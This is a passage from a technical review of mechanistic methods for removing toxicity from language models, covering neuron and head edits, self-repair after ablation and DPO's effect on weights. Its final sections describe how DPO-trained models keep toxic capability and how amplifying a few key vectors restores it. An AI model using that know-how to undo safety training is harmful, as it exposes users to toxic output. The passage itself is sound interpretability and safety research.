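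Beniwal and Singh report that their inference-time edits reduced toxicity by 25% on average. Their table of Meow2X results lists perplexity but no toxicity rates, so the average is hard to check. The same table shows that scaling feed-forward layers in proportion to concentration raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2 on one dataset from 13.6 to 139.3, although they write that the gentler forms of scaling reliably avoid damage to the model.

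The second method, TRNE (Toxicity Reduction via Neuron Editing), changes the weights. It first selects layers whose outputs affect the model's confidence in its next word more strongly on toxic text than on neutral text. In each selected layer it takes the output matrix $W$, the average input $k$ that this matrix receives on toxic text, and a vector $\delta$ for the difference between toxic and neutral text. After the edit, an input $h$ produces

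$$Wh - \alpha\,\delta\,\frac{k \cdot h}{\|k\|^2}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. By default, the method also caps the change at 10% of the size of the matrix.

The fraction is meant to be near one for toxic text and near zero for neutral text, so that the edit affects only toxic text. The near-zero value for neutral text is doubtful, because the researchers took their averages from toxic sentences and polite paraphrases, which share most of their content. If the two averages are similar, the fraction will be close to one for both kinds of text, and the edit will subtract nearly as much from harmless text as from toxic text.

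The table shows TRNE edits to feed-forward layers, in configurations the researchers chose to illustrate good and bad outcomes. LlamaGuard and PolyGuard classify responses as safe or unsafe, and unsafe is a broader category than toxic.

| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Unsafe, LlamaGuard | Unsafe, PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 2 | 0.4% → 0.0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
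| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 5 | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 10 | 2 | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10 | 5 | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 20 | 2.2% → 0.0% | 39.8% → 0.0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

The first four edits left between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the unsafe responses, according to PolyGuard. Feed-forward edits of this kind remove toxicity no more completely than head edits do.

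Once a model is broken, its toxicity score can move in either direction. In the last row, at strength 20 in ten layers, Llama 3.2 produced incoherent text, and both classifiers rated none of it unsafe. The same settings raised Gemma's perplexity from 29.9 to 1,745, but PolyGuard's unsafe rate for Gemma rose by 21 points.

### Why editing attention may have raised toxicity

Editing attention alone raised the share of responses that PolyGuard rated unsafe by 4.6 percentage points in TinyLlama and 3.6 in Llama 3.2. In the same comparison, editing feed-forward layers lowered it by 6.4 and 5.6 points, respectively. Beniwal and Singh conclude that feed-forward layers hold more direct toxic associations, while attention processes context and disturbing it causes other problems.

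The results support this less strongly than they appear to. The increases are small, and the table gives two different PolyGuard rates for the unedited Llama 3.2, 37.8% and 39.8%, so repeated runs of the same model can differ by two points. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which would fit a test of 500 responses. If the test did use 500, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs would be about three points, and chance could explain the increases but not the 14.8-point fall in TinyLlama.

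The comparison may not be fair to attention either. In TRNE, $\delta$ starts as a difference between inputs to the output matrix, but the edit subtracts it from the matrix's output. For feed-forward layers, the method first multiplies $\delta$ by $W$ to convert it into an output. The published rule applies this conversion only if the input and output have different lengths. Beniwal and Singh describe the attention matrix as square, so the rule would skip the conversion and subtract a vector whose coordinates have a different meaning in the output. If their code follows the rule, the attention edit is closer to adding an arbitrary vector than to removing a toxic direction.

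TRNE also changes the output matrix of a whole attention block, which mixes the outputs of all its heads. Basile and colleagues inverted only selected heads in Mistral-7B and reduced toxicity on both of their prompt sets. The toxicity increases in Beniwal and Singh's study therefore don't suggest that editing attention generally makes models more toxic.

LlamaGuard, by contrast, rated the models as improved after the attention edits. Beniwal and Singh suggest that the edited models refused more requests and that PolyGuard counts refusals against a model, while LlamaGuard ignores them. They don't report refusal rates, which would test this. The disagreement could also come from the prompt they gave PolyGuard, which asks about both the user's request and the model's response but calls for a single verdict. Toxic requests could push that verdict towards "unsafe" whatever the response, which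 might also help explain why PolyGuard's baseline rates are 25 to 40 points higher than LlamaGuard's.

The toxicity rates measured by LlamaGuard were already low, so they could not fall much. Beniwal and Singh say the edit to Gemma completely eliminated toxicity by LlamaGuard's measure, but with 500 responses, a fall from 0.4% to zero would be a change of two responses. Their advice to use several classifiers is sensible, but here the classifiers disagree, so it is unclear whether editing attention made the models better or worse.

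### Early layers, late layers or everywhere

Beniwal and Singh's statements about location conflict. They write in the abstract that toxicity is disproportionately encoded in early feed-forward layers, in the results that it is "distributed across both attention and MLP components", and in the conclusion that toxic knowledge is "localized rather than distributed". The results best fit the statement that it is distributed across both components, because the location varied by model. Meow2X gave its highest scores to early feed-forward layers in Qwen2.5 and to late attention layers in Gemma. TRNE selected early layers in TinyLlama but layers 19 to 23 in Llama 3.2.

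Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, also point to early feed-forward layers, this time in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers. They collected about 1,300 innocuous-looking prompts that lead the model to toxic completions and applied causal tracing. The method has three steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every internal state.
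2. Run it again with random noise added to the most toxic phrase in the prompt, which makes the toxic completion less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved state put back, and measure how much of the toxic token's probability returns.

For most prompts, putting back states in the first six layers had the largest effect.

They then edited feed-forward layers with MEMIT, which rewrites weights so that the model continues a chosen phrase with new text. The table gives results for edits that replaced toxic continuations with a stock refusal.

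| Feed-forward layers edited | Toxic completions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| One layer chosen by tracing | 56.2% | 88.6 |
| Several layers chosen by tracing | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |

Das and colleagues report in their abstract that editing cut toxicity from 62.86% to 28.61%. They got that result by editing random layers. When they edited several of the layers that tracing had identified, more than half of the completions were still toxic, and perplexity rose by almost the same amount.

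The random edits also damaged the text in ways that perplexity did not capture. In one sample, the model repeats "provocative prompts", a phrase from the stock refusal, over and over. On a subset of 100 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave the text an average coherence rating of 2.73 after random edits and 3.29 after edits to traced layers. Part of the fall to 28.6% is therefore probably due to a loss of coherence.

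Tracing was more useful when Das and colleagues lowered the probability of the toxic token instead of teaching the model a replacement. On the same subset, applying this deletion method to the traced layers left 22.3% of completions toxic, compared with 31.3% for ordinary editing of the same layers, and produced more coherent text. They did not test whether any of the edits work on prompts not used for editing.

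Even if early feed-forward layers matter for toxicity, their effect may still depend on attention heads. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so what it adds earlier in the prompt can reach the final position only through attention heads. Some of the toxicity that Das and colleagues traced to early layers must take that route, and editing the right heads could block it. But when late feed-forward layers write toxic tokens at the final position, editing earlier heads removes the layers' contribution only if it changes the input that activates them.

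### Detecting toxicity and generating it

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Experts*, much as Wang and colleagues do, that earlier detoxification methods confuse components that detect toxicity with components that generate it. Meow2X is open to this objection because it looks for components that behave differently when the prompt is toxic. It is also biased towards components with large outputs, because it adds up raw differences.

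The main target of Shaik and colleagues is a method from *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), which picks neurons whose activity separates toxic from non-toxic text, then weakens or silences them. *Whispering Experts* had already reported that silencing more than about 2,000 neurons raised perplexity and started to increase toxicity again. Shaik and colleagues found that few neurons separate the two kinds of text well. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, 18.6% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 scored above 0.5 and only 7.1% above 0.55. When they silenced the selected neurons in LLaMA-2, toxicity fell from 11.13% to zero, but perplexity rose from 6.2 to more than 43,000.

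Their alternative, EigenShift, edits the unembedding matrix. It uses singular value decomposition to break the matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength. It then compares the model's final vectors just before toxic words with those just before other words, finds the directions along which they differ most and reduces the strength of those directions. In LLaMA-2, this lowered the share of toxic outputs from 11.13% to 4.71% but raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.8. In MPT-7B, the share fell from 11.13% to 2.33% with almost no change in perplexity. In GPT-2-XL, it fell only from 8.80% to 8.01%.

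Shaik and colleagues claim that the edit preserves the model's ability to detect toxicity because detection and generation occupy separate parts of the final matrix, the unembedding. A simpler explanation is that the unembedding comes after every layer, so changing it cannot alter what those layers compute as they read a text, including any detection of toxicity.

The unembedding acts on the sum of the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward layers, so weakening a direction there reduces every component's contribution along it. The edit can therefore work without anyone knowing which component produced a toxic word. For the same reason, we can't tell from the fall in toxicity how much of the toxicity came from feed-forward layers and how much from heads.

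## Whether other components compensate for an edited head

Removing a head often changes what later components contribute, because they depend on the head's output. The example of a slur that leads a neutral word by 3.8 logits left this out. In some experiments, the changes in later components made up for most of what the edit removed. Those experiments tested models on recalling facts, predicting ordinary text, completing a sentence with the right name or judging a statement true or false, but not on toxicity.

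### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate two effects of an edit. Let $a$ be a head's normal output and $a'$ its output after the edit. Write $m(a)$ for what the later components output when the head outputs $a$, and $y$ for the logit of some token. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = y(a', m(a)) - y(a, m(a))$$

$$\text{total effect} = y(a', m(a')) - y(a, m(a))$$

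The direct effect holds the later components at the outputs they had before the edit, while the total effect lets them respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to it. Both teams hold the final normalisation fixed when they calculate direct effects, so any change in the normalisation counts towards self-repair.

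In the slur example, one head supplies 1.2 of the 3.8-logit lead. Suppose a researcher removes it and the lead falls by only 0.5, to 3.3. Self-repair is $-0.5 - (-1.2) = 0.7$, so other components have restored more than half of what the head supplied. The slur's probability falls from 97.8% to 96.4%. Without compensation, it would have fallen to 93.1%.

Self-repair can also be negative. This happens when later components relied on the head and do less without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. If the lead fell by 1.5, for example, self-repair would be −0.3. The formula also covers stronger edits. Inverting the head changes its direct effect by −2.4, so if the lead fell by 1.7, self-repair would again be 0.7.

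### Removing whole attention layers

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention or feed-forward layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts, then measured the logit of the token that had the highest logit in the intact model.

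"The Hydra Effect" reports that, on most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. The total effect was expected to be at least as large, since later layers would also lose an input. In the examples examined closely, one later attention layer contributed more to the token after the removal, and the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect.

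McGrath and colleagues found a second kind of compensation. Some late feed-forward layers lower the score of the top-ranked token. When the researchers removed an attention layer that had promoted that token, these feed-forward layers lowered its score by less. This effect accounted for more of the model's response when the removed layer was deeper, and for nearly all of it at layer 23 of 32.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, where they were strongest. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth.

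Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model compensated even though it was trained without dropout. They removed whole layers, each containing many heads, so the 70% figure may not apply to an edit of one head or a few dozen.

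### Removing single heads

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on general text, using a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token. Most heads matter for only a few tokens, so they averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

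Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair. The compensation was incomplete on average, but it varied so much between tokens that the average is a poor guide to any one prompt. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's own contribution, in which case removing a head that had supported the correct token made that token more likely. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect was almost no help in predicting how far the logit would move.

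Other components may not compensate at all for edits to some heads. Rushing and Nanda mention, without giving measurements, that self-repair doesn't seem to occur for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or for heads that attend to the previous token.

They suggest a reason for the difference. If each layer refines a running prediction of the next token, several heads may be able to do the same job. The first head to do it would also signal that the job is done, and later heads would then stay inactive. If the first head were removed, the next could do the job instead. In support, they point to heads that contribute less when researchers feed those heads' own output back into their input. They call the idea speculative, and it would not apply to jobs that only one head can do.

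### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the final vector, so removing it makes the vector smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies the output of the remaining components.

If $S$ is the divisor before the edit and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other component changes, the slur's new lead is

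$$\frac{S}{S'}\,(3.8 - 1.2)$$

If the divisor shrank by 5%, the remaining lead would rise from 2.6 to about 2.74. That would be self-repair of 0.14 even if no other head or feed-forward layer changed its output. The divisor would have to shrink by about a fifth to bring the lead back to 3.3, so normalisation could explain some of the 0.7 in the example but probably not all of it.

How often the divisor shrinks depends on the kind of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on tokens where it had a large direct effect. The divisor shrank on every token when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% of tokens when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output on unrelated text.

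Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes about 30%, but they describe this figure sometimes as a share of self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect. They also had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. They caution that the number is a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement.

The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda identify is that some neurons normally counteract a head and do so less once it is removed. McGrath and colleagues saw the same effect in whole feed-forward layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call such neurons erasure neurons. They ablated one late head in Llama-7B and examined the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward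 layer. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

Picking the most helpful neuron out of thousands after the fact exaggerates how much of the result a few neurons explain, because many others shift slightly in both directions and partly cancel out. Which neurons help most also depends on the text. When the researchers ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Switching off a short, fixed list of neurons therefore could not block this compensation.

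### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-documented case of specific heads compensating for others is in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that contribute little until the name movers are removed.

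Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured what each group adds to the lead of the right name over the wrong one.

| Direct contribution to the right name's lead | Intact model | Without the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| **Actual lead, all components** | **2.57** | **2.29** |

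The name movers supplied 2.52 logits, but removing them lowered the lead by only 0.28. Self-repair made up for the other 2.24 or so, about 89% of their direct contribution. A researcher who judged these heads by ablating them would have concluded that they hardly matter.

The backup heads gained 1.11 logits and the other 133 heads gained 1.17, so a little over half of the compensation among heads came from outside the documented backup group. Those 133 include heads that reduce the intact model's preference for the right name.

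Methods that examine only the intact model are poorly suited to finding backups, which by definition do little there. Gong and colleagues therefore test each candidate twice:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the primary heads (here, the name movers), ablate the candidate again and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the first result from the second and rank the candidates by the increase.

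If $z_M$ stands for the model's logits after removing the set of heads $M$, and $S$ is the primary set, the score for candidate $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared size of the change, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. It ignores any shift common to all logits, which would not affect the probabilities.

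With this score, a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them in the intact model does so 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Still, only four of the score's top eight heads are documented backups. The method also needs someone to supply the correct primary set. Sets of three other heads that did similar damage gave rankings no better than chance.

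A further test shows that the backups' response supports the output. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that they could not respond. The lead fell by a further 0.57. Freezing eight heads chosen by an unrelated method, none of them documented backups, lowered it by 1.36, which again suggests that compensation spreads well beyond the documented backups.

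The response also grows gradually. When the researchers scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps, rather than deleting these heads outright, the size of the backups' output rose to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times normal. The output size of randomly chosen heads stayed within 1% of normal. The backups' 15% increase is much smaller than the threefold rise in their contribution to the right name because output size covers everything these heads write, and only a small part of that favours one name over the other.

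Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested 12 combinations of sentence form and primary set in GPT-2 Small, and compared their ranking of the heads with each head's share of the repair on new prompts. The correlation was positive in 11 combinations but averaged only 0.12.

### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu challenge how all these results have been read. They argue that later components always respond to a head's signal, in proportion to its strength, and that part of this response opposes the head even in the intact model. On their account, removing the head ends this opposition rather than causing the later components to start compensating.

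Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal to test whether a backup switches on when the signal vanishes or responds in proportion all along. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish these two cases, because it only compares the model with and without the component.

They gave four chat models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single detail. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried a little over half of the verdict. They then set the core's activation to values between the two it takes on a pair of statements. If $m$ is the midpoint of those two values and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the current statement's, setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of

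$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 is the normal state. At 0 the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer.

Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict came close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The first term is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. They tested 81 directions in the later layers, most of them single neurons, and found 52 counterweights, 16 relays and 13 with no clear slope. The balance might differ in a random sample, since they chose directions that visibly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

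The slur example shows how a counterweight could produce the same self-repair. Suppose the dose is 1 with the head at full strength and 0 with it removed. A later component with $\text{own}_r = -0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.7$ reduces the slur's lead by 0.9 in the intact model, but by only 0.2 once the head is removed. The lead therefore falls by 0.5 instead of 1.2, so self-repair is 0.7, even though no component has switched on. If the same linear relationship held down to a dose of −1, inverting the head would produce twice as much compensation. The slur would still lead by 2.8, compared with 1.4 if the later component had not responded.

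### Why the replacement value matters

The dose formula also shows why different ablations can give different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2. Setting the neuron to the midpoint gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero gives −2, which is well past the value for the opposite answer. If the activations had been 1 and −1, setting the neuron to zero would have been neutral. Zero ablation can therefore be a mild edit on one prompt and an extreme one on another.

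Replacing a head's output with its average can cause the same problem on individual prompts. In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues found that this gave a neutral dose for name movers on a typical prompt. But for one of the two name movers they studied, 40% of prompts fell outside the range where the relationship is linear. Such uncontrolled doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported.

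The choice of replacement value seems to matter less for identifying which heads compensate. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with zero, average, resampled and random values, and it separated backup heads from other heads about equally well each time. They did not report how the amount of compensation changed with the replacement value.

### How well the objection holds up

Earlier work fits this explanation. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers suppress the leading token, and that they suppress it less when other components promote it less, in a roughly linear response. Rushing and Nanda warned that self-repair might be a by-product of something else. A proportional response would also produce the near-even steps in Gong and colleagues' results.

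Ahmad and colleagues' best evidence outside the true-or-false task comes from the name-mover circuit, because other researchers had chosen the heads. They changed the output of two name movers in GPT-2 Small and tested ten heads in the layers above. Seven had reliable slopes, all negative. But most of the response came from one head, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times the next largest. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whatever the model is about to predict. The documented backup heads had slopes of −0.13 or weaker.

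The idea that a head compensates by easing its opposition to the right answer fits the suppressing head well, but the backups less well. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backups together favoured the right name even before the ablation. Such a head can still count as a counterweight, because the definition depends only on whether its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. The slopes support a standing response to the core, which doesn't require the head to have opposed the right answer.

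The studies also disagree about head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a clear example of a dormant backup, since its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after they remove three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its slope from zero, but they altered only two name movers, swapped in values from a partner prompt instead of zeros, and measured total rather than direct contributions. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

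They can reject an abrupt switch, at least for the components they tested, but they also haven't shown that the response is exactly linear. They fitted each line at three doses and then predicted the results at doses in between, where almost any smooth curve would predict well. In their own test, a curved fit predicted those results considerably better than the straight line.

They also found normalisation less important than Rushing and Nanda did, attributing at most 4.5% of the response to it in the cases they checked. The two findings may be compatible, because swapping in a value from a similar prompt does not necessarily shrink the final vector the way removing a head's output does. Gong and colleagues replaced the output with zeros instead. When they held the normalisation fixed as a check, the documented backups kept about 80% of their increase.

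A standing response hinders toxicity removal as much as a new one, because in both cases the slur's logit falls by less than the head had contributed. The two differ in how predictable they are. If the response is proportional, compensation grows with the strength of the edit, and researchers could estimate it by turning a head down slightly before they commit to a full edit.

### What carries over to toxic words

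Neither these four studies nor the three head-editing studies report self-repair on toxic tokens, so it is unknown whether compensation accounts for any of the toxicity left after a head edit.

The effect of normalisation is the safest finding to apply to toxicity, because normalisation works the same way whatever the next word is. If an edit shrinks the final vector, normalisation scales it back up, which magnifies any lead a slur still has over other words. A steering vector could reduce that lead if it made the final vector larger.

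Other components may compensate for an edited head by opposing its output less, and this seems plausible for toxic words too. Duan and colleagues found feed-forward vectors that suppress obscenities. If a toxic head normally activates some of these vectors, editing the head would weaken the suppression. Duan and colleagues did not edit heads, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

Compensation may also be weaker for slurs than for the tokens studied so far. McGrath and colleagues measured the model's top-ranked token, and Rushing and Nanda measured correct tokens that a head was strongly promoting. Some of the suppression they describe acts on whichever token is ranked highest. A slur that is only one of many possible continuations may never be suppressed much, so removing the head would lift little suppression. And if only a few heads can promote a certain slur, there may be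 no backup head to take over.

The number and position of the edited heads probably also matter. In Rushing and Nanda's tests, self-repair was common among heads in later layers, and all four heads that Pettyjohn edited in GPT-2 were in the last third of the model. CausalDetox masked 36 heads together. Masking many heads may also disable some of the heads that would have compensated, or it may break components that depended on the masked heads, so results from editing single heads are weak evidence for the effect of editing many.

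Compensation probably also occurs after edits other than ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also disturbed their models with a learned change to the weights, and the same later components responded. Steering and fine-tuning could therefore trigger compensation too, although fine-tuning that altered the later components might change how they respond.

### How to measure it for a particular edit

Researchers could settle the question for a given edit with tools that already exist. On individual tokens, the procedure would be:

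1. Collect texts at which the unedited model gives a toxic word a substantial probability, and choose a neutral alternative for each.
2. Record how much every head and feed-forward layer contributes to the toxic word's lead over the alternative.
3. Apply the edit, run the same texts again and record the contributions again. Both runs must use identical text, since otherwise a different earlier word could cause the change.
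4. Subtract the change in the edited heads' direct contributions from the change in the lead. The remainder is self-repair.
5. Divide that remainder among later heads, feed-forward layers and the final normalisation, as Rushing and Nanda do.
6. Repeat with several edit strengths and replacement values, and with random heads from the same layers whose outputs change by a similar amount.

If toxic words keep most of their lead and self-repair is near zero, parallel pathways are responsible. If self-repair is large, the fifth step shows where it comes from. The results should be reported prompt by prompt, because breakage on some prompts could mask strong compensation on a few others in an average.

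Toxicity scores for whole passages need a different test, because the edited and unedited models soon generate different text. At each new token, a researcher could run the unedited model on the text so far, add the edit's change to the heads' outputs directly to the final vector, and keep the normalisation divisor from the unedited run. This applies the edit's direct effect while preventing later components from responding to it. The researcher could then compare the toxicity of this text with that of text from the ordinary edited model.

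The CausalDetox masking test lacks a measure of how much the other components' contribution changes. Subtracting the score of a version with only the direct effects of masking from the masked model's score of 0.2088 would give an approximate figure, because toxicity scores don't add up as neatly as logits.

Gong and colleagues' ranking could then identify which heads had become more important, with the 36 masked heads as the primary set. They report scoring all 1,024 heads of the similar Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts in six minutes with one graphics processor, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

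## Whether the capacity for toxicity stays in the weights

Even if nothing compensates for an edit, the weights may keep the capacity to produce toxic text. The best evidence comes from models detoxified with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the rejected one. It uses a frozen copy of the original model as a reference to discourage large changes.

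### Toxic vectors before and after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. Like Duan and colleagues, they used a classifier's toxic direction to find toxic value vectors in the feed-forward layers, and picked the 128 closest to that direction. Many of these vectors promote swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text.

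The researchers used Wikipedia sentences as prompts for DPO. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's most likely text, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 while a classifier steered it towards toxicity. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score was 0.208, and perplexity had risen from 21.7 to 23.3.

The weights had hardly moved. Throughout the model, including the attention heads and the toxic value vectors, they had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. What had changed was how strongly the toxic vectors fired. Each value vector has a matching key vector $k_i$, and its coefficient is

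$$m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and $\sigma$ is a curve called GeLU, which passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to just below zero. DPO had shifted $x$ by a small offset that lowered its dot product with the toxic keys.

Lee and colleagues traced this offset to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors belong to inactive neurons, whose coefficients are slightly negative. If a coefficient is −0.1, changing the value vector by $d$ adds $-0.1d$ to the residual stream. The value vectors therefore moved in the direction opposite to the offset they produced.

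The researchers multiplied seven toxic key vectors by ten in the DPO model to show that the toxic vectors still worked. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and perplexity did not increase.

The researchers say this enlarges the region of activations that triggers the toxic vectors. But in their formula, multiplying $k_i$ by ten never changes the sign of $x \cdot k_i$, so it mainly makes a vector activate more strongly where it was already active. For example, a dot product of 0.3 gives a coefficient of about 0.19 before the change and 3.0 after it. They also don't report testing the same change in the original GPT-2 or with random key vectors, so the close match to the original score may be a coincidence. The result is good evidence that the weights can still produce toxic text, but weaker evidence that DPO works mainly by making these particular vectors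 less active.

### Many small shifts

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that second claim in four models. In each original model, they set chosen feed-forward neurons to their average activations in the DPO-trained version. If DPO worked by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should reproduce most of its effect.

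| Model | Original toxicity score | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction from those 256 | All neurons that became less toxic patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

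The most toxic neurons accounted for at most a quarter of the effect. Lee and colleagues' explanation fits GPT-2 Medium, the model they studied, best, and it fits Llama and Gemma poorly.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changes the activation of neurons throughout the feed-forward layers. If $t$ is the toxic direction, a neuron with activation $m_i$ and output vector $v_i$ contributes $m_i\, v_i \cdot t$ to toxicity. This contribution falls if the activation decreases when $v_i$ points towards $t$, or increases when $v_i$ points away from it. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons came to contribute less to toxicity and the rest more, and the total fell.

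The researchers sort the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by the direction of the vector and the sign of its coefficient. These groups cover every possible case, so they are categories rather than four separate mechanisms. Patching all four groups leaves out every neuron that contributed more, which helps to explain why it beat DPO in two models. The experiment doesn't measure how much of DPO's effect passes through attention heads, because the researchers patched only feed-forward neurons.

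Yang and colleagues then built an edit that imitates these shifts while the model runs. It adjusts about 55% of the neurons, lowering their contributions towards toxicity by 1% and raising their contributions against it by 1%. Toxicity scores fell at least as far as with DPO in all four models, to between 0.125 and 0.241, but word overlap with real Wikipedia text fell somewhat more than with DPO. A version that defined the toxic direction from five offensive words and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "peace", came close to DPO or beat it.

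The newer study corrects the account of how DPO lowers toxicity but supports the finding that the weights barely change. The two experiments are compatible, because amplifying seven vectors can bring toxicity back even if suppressing them did little to reduce it. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities, so small disruptions anywhere in the model might expose them. They did not disrupt the model to test this, but other researchers have done so by training models further.

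### How quickly a deleted concept returns

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studies the removal of the concept of place names from small models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. In DistilBERT, the researchers zeroed the weights of the half of the neurons most associated with place names. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data.

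After the deletion, the concept of place names had partly moved to other layers. The last layer's share of the neurons that responded most to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons that took over the concept tended to have represented something similar before, though Lo and colleagues caution that this relationship is loose. For example, one neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Damascus" as well.

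Recovery was fast partly because the models were retrained directly on the deleted task. In DistilGPT2, which is closer to the models in the toxicity studies, recovery may also have been fast because the deletion had little effect. Deleting the place-name neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

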